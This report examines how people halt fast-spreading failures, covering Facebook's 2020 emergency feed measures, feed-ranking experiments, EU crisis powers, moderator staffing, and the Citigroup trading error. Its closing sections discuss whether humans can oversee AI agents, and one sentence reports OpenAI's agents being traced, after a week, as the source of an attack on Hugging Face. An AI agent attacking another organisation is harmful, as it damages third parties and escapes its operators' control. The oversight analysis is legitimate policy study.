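Facebook most needed to slow Stop the Steal, a movement that claimed Democrats had stolen the election from Donald Trump. Its first Facebook group gained 361,292 members in just over 22 hours before Facebook deleted it on 5 November. Copies replaced it, and by the end of the month there were 321 such groups, and Facebook had acted against 43. Facebook's software had trouble classifying groups less than two or three weeks old, and the groups could become large in about that time.

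Just 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations, so the limit on invitations suited the problem. It held back 400 people in the first group on 4 November alone. But a later internal assessment found that the limit reduced the number of people joining groups by 3–5% and had no statistically significant effect on the harms Facebook cared about most. An average over all groups could easily hide a large effect on a few dangerous ones. Weeks after the riot, Facebook's growth team cited the lost growth to argue for lifting all the group measures.

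Rioters broke into the Capitol just after 2 pm on 6 January 2021. *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection* (Riley, 2021) reports that managers approved further measures at emergency meetings later that day, including slowing some viral videos and demoting posts that incited violence. Facebook already had the tools and could restore some of them the same day, so most of the delay was in deciding to use them.

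People disagree about why Facebook waited. Former employees often blame its wish for growth. But committee investigators reported in Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation* that supporters of bold action at the platforms met political resistance more often than openly financial resistance. The draft describes a long-standing fear of angering Republicans. Facebook said it had adjusted its measures in response to signals on the platform and advice from law enforcement, and that it was wrong to call these steps the reason for the attack. The records can't settle that last point, because the same claims also appeared on television, on other platforms and in the president's speeches.

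### A chronological feed, and a disputed experiment

A more drastic way to slow a feed is to stop ranking posts and show those from followed accounts, newest first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested this with Meta's cooperation in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the normal one.

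The volunteers spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the ranking seems to protect people from it.

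But Facebook's 63 break-glass measures changed the ranked feed that served as the comparison during the experiment, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* In a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, they found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than in the rest of the year they examined. So the experiment may have compared a chronological feed with an emergency version of the ranked one.

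The period with the lower share covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If views were spread evenly across the experiment and the 24% applies equally to both ways of measuring, a rough calculation suggests that without the emergency measures, the ranked feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less.

The dates don't match exactly, though. Facebook had lifted the news-quality measure from 10 December to 13 January and again from 16 February, while Bagchi and colleagues examined the whole period until March. They acknowledge that the two datasets measure untrustworthy content differently and that the public doesn't know exactly when most of the measures applied. Their evidence is enough to undermine a general claim about Facebook's algorithm, but not to show how the normal feed would have performed.

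In *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, Jackson (2024), who helped write the leaked committee draft, reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results and replied that they had already warned against simple readings of them. Their paper had said a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a fair defence of the paper, but a reader had no way to know that the ranking had changed partway through. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely, Courthouse News reported.

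Cutting exposure may also do little to change what people believe. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes another experiment from the same election, which removed about 70% of the content from untrustworthy sources in volunteers' feeds for several months. This had no measurable effect on their attitudes. The average user already saw little of this content, and a small group saw most of it. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher fears that platforms will use the study to exonerate themselves. An average over volunteers is also weak evidence of whether a few thousand heavy users might organise a riot.

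### Why switching off does not undo the effects

Switching to a chronological feed stops the ranking but doesn't necessarily reverse its earlier effects. The best evidence comes from an experiment on X that did not need the company's permission. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The experiment was completed by 4,965 people.

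Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably than people who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on these opinions. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

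The likely reason is that the algorithm changed which accounts people follow. It showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users followed them. Gauthier and colleagues found that, in the chronological setting at the end of the experiment, people who had spent it on the algorithm would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who had never switched. Switching to a chronological feed therefore removes only part of the algorithm's influence, because users still follow accounts they found through it.

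Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the researchers inferred persistence from two groups of people. The 24% who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment began may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The results also come from one platform in one summer. Still, the same mechanism could explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes after switching off Facebook's ranking.

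A full reset of a feed would have to cover the accounts a user follows as well as the recommendations. In November 2024, Instagram announced a reset button that clears a user's recommendations and lets them review the accounts they follow. Users still have to remember why they followed each account, and the reset doesn't undo any effect the feed has already had on their opinions.

### Reranking hostile posts

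A platform could keep ranking posts but change which ones it favours. Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues tried this on X without the company's help in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension. A language model scored the political posts in their feeds for hostility to the other party and for anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension then moved those posts up or down.

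After ten days, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The change is small, although Piccardi and colleagues say American feelings typically shift about that much in three years. This two-way effect is consistent with the study of X's two feeds, because the extension kept filtering posts from accounts that users already followed, whereas a chronological feed shows them all. Ten days is too short to show whether the warmth lasts, and somebody has to decide which posts count as hostile.

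Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg are more pessimistic in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). They built a simple social network and filled it with language-model users that could post, repost and follow. Even without a sophisticated ranking system, the users sorted themselves into partisan groups, a few accounts got most of the attention, and extreme posts spread furthest. The researchers tried six changes, and none solved all three problems. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but gave extreme posts a bigger advantage.

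Their explanation is that reposting and following reinforce each other. People repost emotional material, the repost brings its author new followers, and those followers shape what circulates next. If real networks work this way, turning off the ranking removes only one of the loops. But language models are trained on a great deal of online argument and may exaggerate how partisan people are, so the simulation is better evidence that the loop is possible than of how strong it is.

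### Europe's crisis powers

Facebook chose when to start and stop its emergency measures, but the EU's Digital Services Act gives a public authority, the European Commission, some power over platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 36 lets the Commission act in a crisis, which the law defines as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Commission first needs a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which consists of the national regulators.

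The Commission can then order a platform to assess whether its service contributes to the threat. According to Hannes Snellman's *Crisis response mechanism*, the Commission can also require the platform to find and apply effective, proportionate measures to limit that contribution. These could include changes to the recommendation system. The order can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more if the Board recommends this.

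Article 48 covers preparation by letting the Board recommend that the Commission draw up voluntary crisis protocols with platforms. Under these, platforms might display official information prominently or name a contact person for emergencies. Each protocol must specify what triggers it, who does what, how long it lasts and how it will protect freedom of expression. In November 2025, a commissioner said the Commission was preparing an incidents and crisis protocol for major cases of information manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

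The Commission would have to publish any decision to use Article 36, and there is no public sign that it had done so by late 2026. The "rapid response" system that the EU activated before Hungary's election in April 2026 is separate, though people sometimes confuse the two. That system comes from a code of conduct, under which fact-checkers and other groups flag posts and platforms review them under their own rules. Brussels Signal's *EC launches DSA crackdown on ‘disinformation’ ahead of Hungary elections* (2026) nonetheless describes it as a way to make platforms act.

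Article 36 looks too slow for the failures that spread fastest. The national regulators have to agree on a recommendation, then the Commission has to decide, and then the platform has to choose its measures. That could work for a pandemic or a war, but the false tariff headline of 2025 came and went in about half an hour.

### The free-speech objection

People especially need to be able to criticise the government in an emergency, but an official who can order changes to a feed may be tempted to treat criticism as part of the threat. Negotiators added the crisis mechanism to the Digital Services Act late, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Civil-liberties groups such as European Digital Rights protested that it would let the Commission declare an emergency by itself and control speech with few limits. The requirement for a recommendation from the Board and the three-month limit partly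 address that complaint.

They had some reason to worry. During riots in France in July 2023, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the law, said that platforms could be banned if they didn't immediately remove calls to revolt. After dozens of organisations objected, he clarified that suspension was a last resort and that the courts would make the final decision.

Defenders point out that an order must be strictly necessary and proportionate, that the Commission must publish it and report to the European Parliament, and that the platform chooses the measures. Letting the platform choose keeps officials from picking out individual posts, but this protection is weaker than it looks because a company that could be fined 6% of its worldwide turnover has good reason to slow its feed more than it needs to.

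Limits that ignore content are a better answer. Capping forwards or pausing anything that spreads unusually fast doesn't require anyone to decide what is true, so it gives officials less room to target opponents. These limits still affect some people more than others. A protest that relies on last-minute messages loses more from a forwarding limit than a ministry with a television channel does. A pause could also delay a true warning about a fire, since it spreads as fast as a false one. Exempting trusted sources would help true warnings get through, but someone would have to choose those sources.

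The United States probably couldn't copy Article 36. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show in its feed. That leaves emergency decisions to the companies, which have no duty to explain them. Jackson notes that the full list of Facebook's 63 measures is still not public, so outside researchers can't work out which ones were worth keeping.

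## How many people can intervene

Facebook had prepared 63 emergency measures for the 2020 election, but somebody still had to agree to use them. Somebody also has to decide to use any kill switch or trading halt that doesn't start automatically. To stop a system, a person must be on duty and have access to its controls, the authority to use them, and enough understanding to see that they should.

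Very few people may meet all four conditions at once. A trading firm might have 60 engineers who understand the software that sends out its orders. Of these, 15 can log in to it, and five of those 15 are allowed to disconnect it without asking a manager. If only one of the five is at work at 3 am, the firm depends on that person to intervene at that hour.

The staffing figures that platforms and regulators publish don't show how many people can intervene. Counting them properly would require every firm's access lists and rotas, which firms have good reason to keep private because attackers would want them. The published figures are more useful for judging how much work people could review, and in which languages.

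### Who can stop what

| Who | What they can stop | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Trading desk | Its own firm's orders | A view of other firms' programs |
| Exchange staff | Trading on their own exchange | Power over trading elsewhere |
| Market regulator | Trading in a share or, with more steps, on a whole exchange | A live view of each firm's systems |
| Central bank | The need to sell or withdraw, by lending or buying | Access to the faulty software |
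| Platform engineers | A ranking rule or a whole feed | The authority to decide by themselves |
| Cloud and model suppliers | A service that many firms use | Knowledge of what each customer uses it for |

People who meet every condition but one can still fail. Knight Capital's engineers were on duty and had access to the router, but no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The London Metal Exchange's night staff could change the price bands in the nickel market, but didn't understand them well enough to leave them on. Facebook's engineers could edit the ranking software in 2021, but took months to find the fault.

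A regulator's power to act may also depend on people outside it. The SEC can suspend trading in a single share for up to ten business days on its own, but it can suspend all trading on an exchange only if the president confirms that he doesn't disapprove. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, told the Senate that the SEC had about 4,200 employees in mid-2025, down from about 5,000 the previous autumn. Most of them inspect firms, write rules or investigate misconduct, so the cuts probably affect the SEC's ability to investigate a crash more than its ability to stop one.

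### Moderators by language

The most detailed public counts come from the EU. The largest platforms must report at least every six months on their moderation teams, including the languages they speak, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. These counts cover people who review posts and accounts, but don't show how many engineers can change the ranking, which is needed to fix a fault like Facebook's.

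The number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell 41%, from 6,354 in the first half of 2024, as Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews, to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) on the trade blog Shopifreaks. The EU standardised the reports in between, so a different way of counting may explain some of the fall. TikTok took down about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, and Social Media Today reports that software made 94.1% of those removals without human review.

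X had 2,294 moderators worldwide in 2023, only one of whom had a professional command of Dutch, according to DutchNews.nl's *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). A later edition of X's *DSA Transparency Report*, from before the EU standardised the format, lists 1,275 moderators, none for Dutch. About a third of the moderators had been in their current role for less than a year.

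The next table compares those later X figures with TikTok's for 2024–25, which come from INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate. The last column is a rough estimate of how many TikTok moderators are working at any one time, assuming that each works 40 of the week's 168 hours and that TikTok spreads the shifts evenly.

| Language | X, main language of moderators | TikTok, moderators | TikTok, working at any one time |
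|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,117 | 1,524 | 363 |
| German | 69 | 532 | 127 |
| French | 67 | 509 | 121 |
| Dutch | None listed | 99 | 24 |
| Bulgarian | 1 | 38 | 9 |
| Danish | None listed | 15 | 4 |

A team of fifteen Danish speakers has about four people on duty at a time, before holidays and sick leave. If a false rumour in Danish began spreading quickly at night, one or two of them might be there to read it.

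Comparisons between platforms are less reliable than the table suggests. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first standardised reports, which cover the second half of 2025. A moderator who speaks three languages can be counted three times. Meta lists all its moderators as proficient in English, though only 4% work exclusively in it. YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do, and X reported slightly more English speakers than moderators in total.

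The number of posts also matters. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, a study based on the EU reports, found that millions of people in the EU post in languages for which their platform has no moderator. The Media Leader reported that X had one moderator for Bulgarian, which had about 92,000 tweets a day. Italian had a similar number of moderators and 78 times as many posts, or roughly 7 million a day.

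Moderators don't need to read every post, but teams of this size could not review even all the hateful ones. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates how many hateful tweets Twitter's moderators could have reviewed with its late-2023 staffing. It assumes that three people check each tweet and that each person checks 100 an hour. Moderators would have seen about 25% of the hateful tweets in German and 1% in Spanish. For English, Twitter would have needed thousands of moderators working only on hate speech to raise coverage much.

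### Four hundred alerts an hour

The same arithmetic applies to a bank's control room. Suppose 400 alerts arrive every hour and each takes six minutes to review. That is 40 hours of work, so the bank needs 40 people to keep up. Ten people can review only 100 alerts an hour, which leaves 300 unread. After two hours, 600 are unread, and staff who take them in order are reading alerts that arrived an hour and a half earlier.

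Even 40 people would fall behind at times, because alerts tend to come in bunches. The bank would need at least 168 people working 40-hour weeks to keep 40 on duty around the clock.

Sorting alerts can help more than hiring more people to read them. If software puts the 100 most serious ones first, ten people can read those within the hour. In 2018, the monitoring system at Citigroup's London trading business didn't rank alerts by size or show which orders belonged together, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. That May, an exchange rejected two of Citigroup's orders, one to buy and one to sell the same shares, because they were too big. Staff split the purchase and resubmitted part of it, but didn't see the alert about the sale until after the day's closing auction. The unmatched purchase pushed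 up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back.

More staff can clear a backlog by reviewing different alerts at the same time, but each review still takes just as long. A failure that doubles every minute grows 64-fold during a six-minute review, however many colleagues are reviewing other alerts. A failure that lasts ten seconds ends before anyone can finish reading an alert, so only the people who set the automatic limits beforehand can affect it.

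### Bainbridge's ironies

People also become worse at stepping in when a machine does most of the work. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples mostly from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

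Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may be clumsy at the controls. An operator who has to take over suddenly must also act on very little information about the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

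Watching is hard too. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm isn't working. More fundamentally, the firm is asking a person to check certain decisions that it gave to a computer because the computer makes them better or faster. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

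Her remedies depend on how fast the process fails and how hard or expensive it is to stop. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, she wanted it to be automatic. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so someone or something has to stabilise it. If a process can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. For slower failures, people can gain time with responses they have rehearsed on a simulator. By this reasoning, the best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever practise controlling the real system.

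By her test, a stock exchange could shut down automatically, but a payment system is more like the aircraft, and its staff need to have used the fallback recently enough to trust it.

### Citigroup's bank holiday

The error at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022 is a good test of Bainbridge's argument because regulators reconstructed it almost to the second. It was a bank holiday in Britain, and the staff who monitored the bank's own orders were on leave, so at 8:48 am their desk handed over to one that normally watched clients' orders, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). Eight minutes later, a trader sent the faulty order.

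The intended $58 million sale became a $444 billion order because the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index, each worth about $7,700. One field on the screen should have shown the real total, but a price feed was down and the software used a price of −1 instead. The field therefore read −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

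Only the first 18 of the pop-up's 711 warnings were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks that no trader could override. The trader dismissed all the others with one click. For the size of the whole order, the pop-up showed only a warning that the total wasn't available because market data was missing. A second pop-up showed a total of about $196 billion for the orders that remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

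Within six seconds, the trading system produced another 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The covering desk didn't escalate them. When European share prices dropped, the desk's staff phoned other desks at the bank and checked the news to find out why. A separate monitoring team saw very little, because its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders the trading system had suspended. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

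At 9:07, a risk screen showed a Citigroup trader a fast-growing bet against European shares, where the trader expected a position in the opposite direction. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. The trader had taken about eleven minutes to notice the problem and about three and a half more to decide what to do and act. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, noticed their problem almost at once and lost most of their time afterwards. One index of European shares had fallen by about 4% in the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

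Much of this fits Bainbridge's account. The covering staff had eight minutes to become familiar with orders they didn't normally watch. She warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse an operator, and the trader and the covering desk received nearly a thousand warnings between them. The 284 later alerts all came from one order, but reading those alone would have taken 28 hours at six minutes each. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but the broken price feed produced a number that looked right.

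Bainbridge's argument doesn't fit this case perfectly, because she was mainly worried about people who have to rescue a failing machine. Here a machine let through a person's mistake, and typing in the wrong box is not the loss of skill she had in mind. Automatic controls also blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion, and a person cancelled nearly all the rest before it reached the market.

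Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit since 2013 that would have stopped the whole order. The bank didn't add one in London until eleven days after the error. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, staff had also loosened a control that suspends trading in a share, raising the price move that triggers it from 5% to 15%. They didn't review it until after the error. Adding the New York limit in London would probably have helped more than having more people on duty that morning.

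### Approving every action

A person who approves each action of an AI agent has much the same job as the Citigroup trader in front of the pop-up. If an agent makes 2,000 payments an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the bank needs 17 people. Nearly every payment will be fine, so the reviewers' attention may fade long before a bad one appears.

This supports Breeden's view that people cannot realistically approve every agent action. She thinks the question for financial stability is now both whether firms can use their models well and whether anyone can observe and contain what those models do across the system.

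At three roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers told the Bank of England that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, according to the Bank's summary from early 2026. Several no longer considered it feasible to understand the inner workings of complex models, so they wanted to rely less on that and more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system may do. Participants also described a shortage of people with AI skills, which could be one reason their risk departments were slow to approve new uses.

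The February minutes of the Bank of England's AI consortium record the same concern. Members said the arrangement would come under more strain as firms move agents from the back office into markets, and that faster decisions leave less time to escalate a problem. One member thought errors could become hard to detect from a system's outputs alone, so firms might have to monitor its individual components in real time.

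Firms save money if regulators stop expecting human approval, so their agreement with Breeden is not independent evidence. The arithmetic is still correct, and it also supports a compromise in which the agent needs approval only for the largest 1% of its payments. That is 20 payments an hour, which one person can check in ten minutes, with time to spend longer on each if needed. However, a fault that makes many small wrong payments would get through in the other 99% unless an automatic limit on the total stopped it.

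Records of human involvement can also mislead. X reported to the EU's public database that people had made practically all of its submitted moderation decisions without automation, and had made them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. After a failure, investigators who relied on such records could attribute software's decisions to people.

A company may also be slow to recognize that its own system is the one to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to trace an attack on the AI company Hugging Face to its own agents.

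### A few suppliers with many customers

Concentration reduces the number of people who have to agree to an intervention. In 1998, officials could gather the lenders to one failing hedge fund in a single building, whereas the attempt to save Lehman in 2008 needed consent from a regulator abroad. A big AI supplier could withdraw a faulty model from all its customers with a single decision.

A supplier can withdraw a faulty AI model from all its customers at once, but the fault also reaches all of them. Suppose 100 banks use AI models to screen payments. If 20 suppliers serve five banks each, a bad update from one supplier affects five banks, and the other 95 can carry on. If one supplier serves all 100, the same update affects every bank. Withdrawing the model would then leave every bank without its usual screening at once, so the supplier has good reason to hesitate. With 20 suppliers, stopping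 a fault they all share would take 20 decisions, but such a fault is less likely.

Relying on a single supplier also divides the knowledge and control needed to stop a failure between the supplier and its customers. The supplier's engineers understand the model and can switch it off, but they may not know which customers use it to summarise emails and which use it to release payments. The banks know what they use it for but can't change it. Members of the Bank of England's consortium said firms have limited control over updates from outside suppliers, which often come at short notice. To stop a failure, someone who understands both the model and its uses would have to be reachable in time and have the authority to act.

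The consortium was also concerned that a few companies provide much of the specialist expertise. If 20 banks each name the same five engineers at a supplier in their emergency plans, adding up the plans gives 100 experts when there are only five. The moderators' languages were double counted in the same way, but the consequences here are worse because all 20 banks would call the engineers on the same morning.

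Repairing the damage takes far more people than stopping the failure. After CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 2024, its customers' staff still had to repair many computers one by one. If each repair took 15 minutes, a million computers would take 250,000 hours, or more than 6,000 people working a 40-hour week. Extra staff speed up repairs because they can work on different machines at the same time.

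Some participants in the Bank of England's roundtables expected switching between AI providers to become harder as firms build the models into agents throughout their main business. If a model fails, a bank that can't switch has to wait for its supplier's engineers to fix it, however many of its own staff are on duty.

Authority can be concentrated within a company as well. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls X, so either could order a change to a feed the same day without persuading a committee. If either man hesitates or decides wrongly, nobody else at his company can overrule him.

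On balance, concentration is most useful for stopping services that people can do without for a few hours, such as a tool that drafts research notes. For payments, it is more likely to be a weakness, unless each bank has both a fallback that doesn't depend on the same supplier and enough trained people at work to run it.
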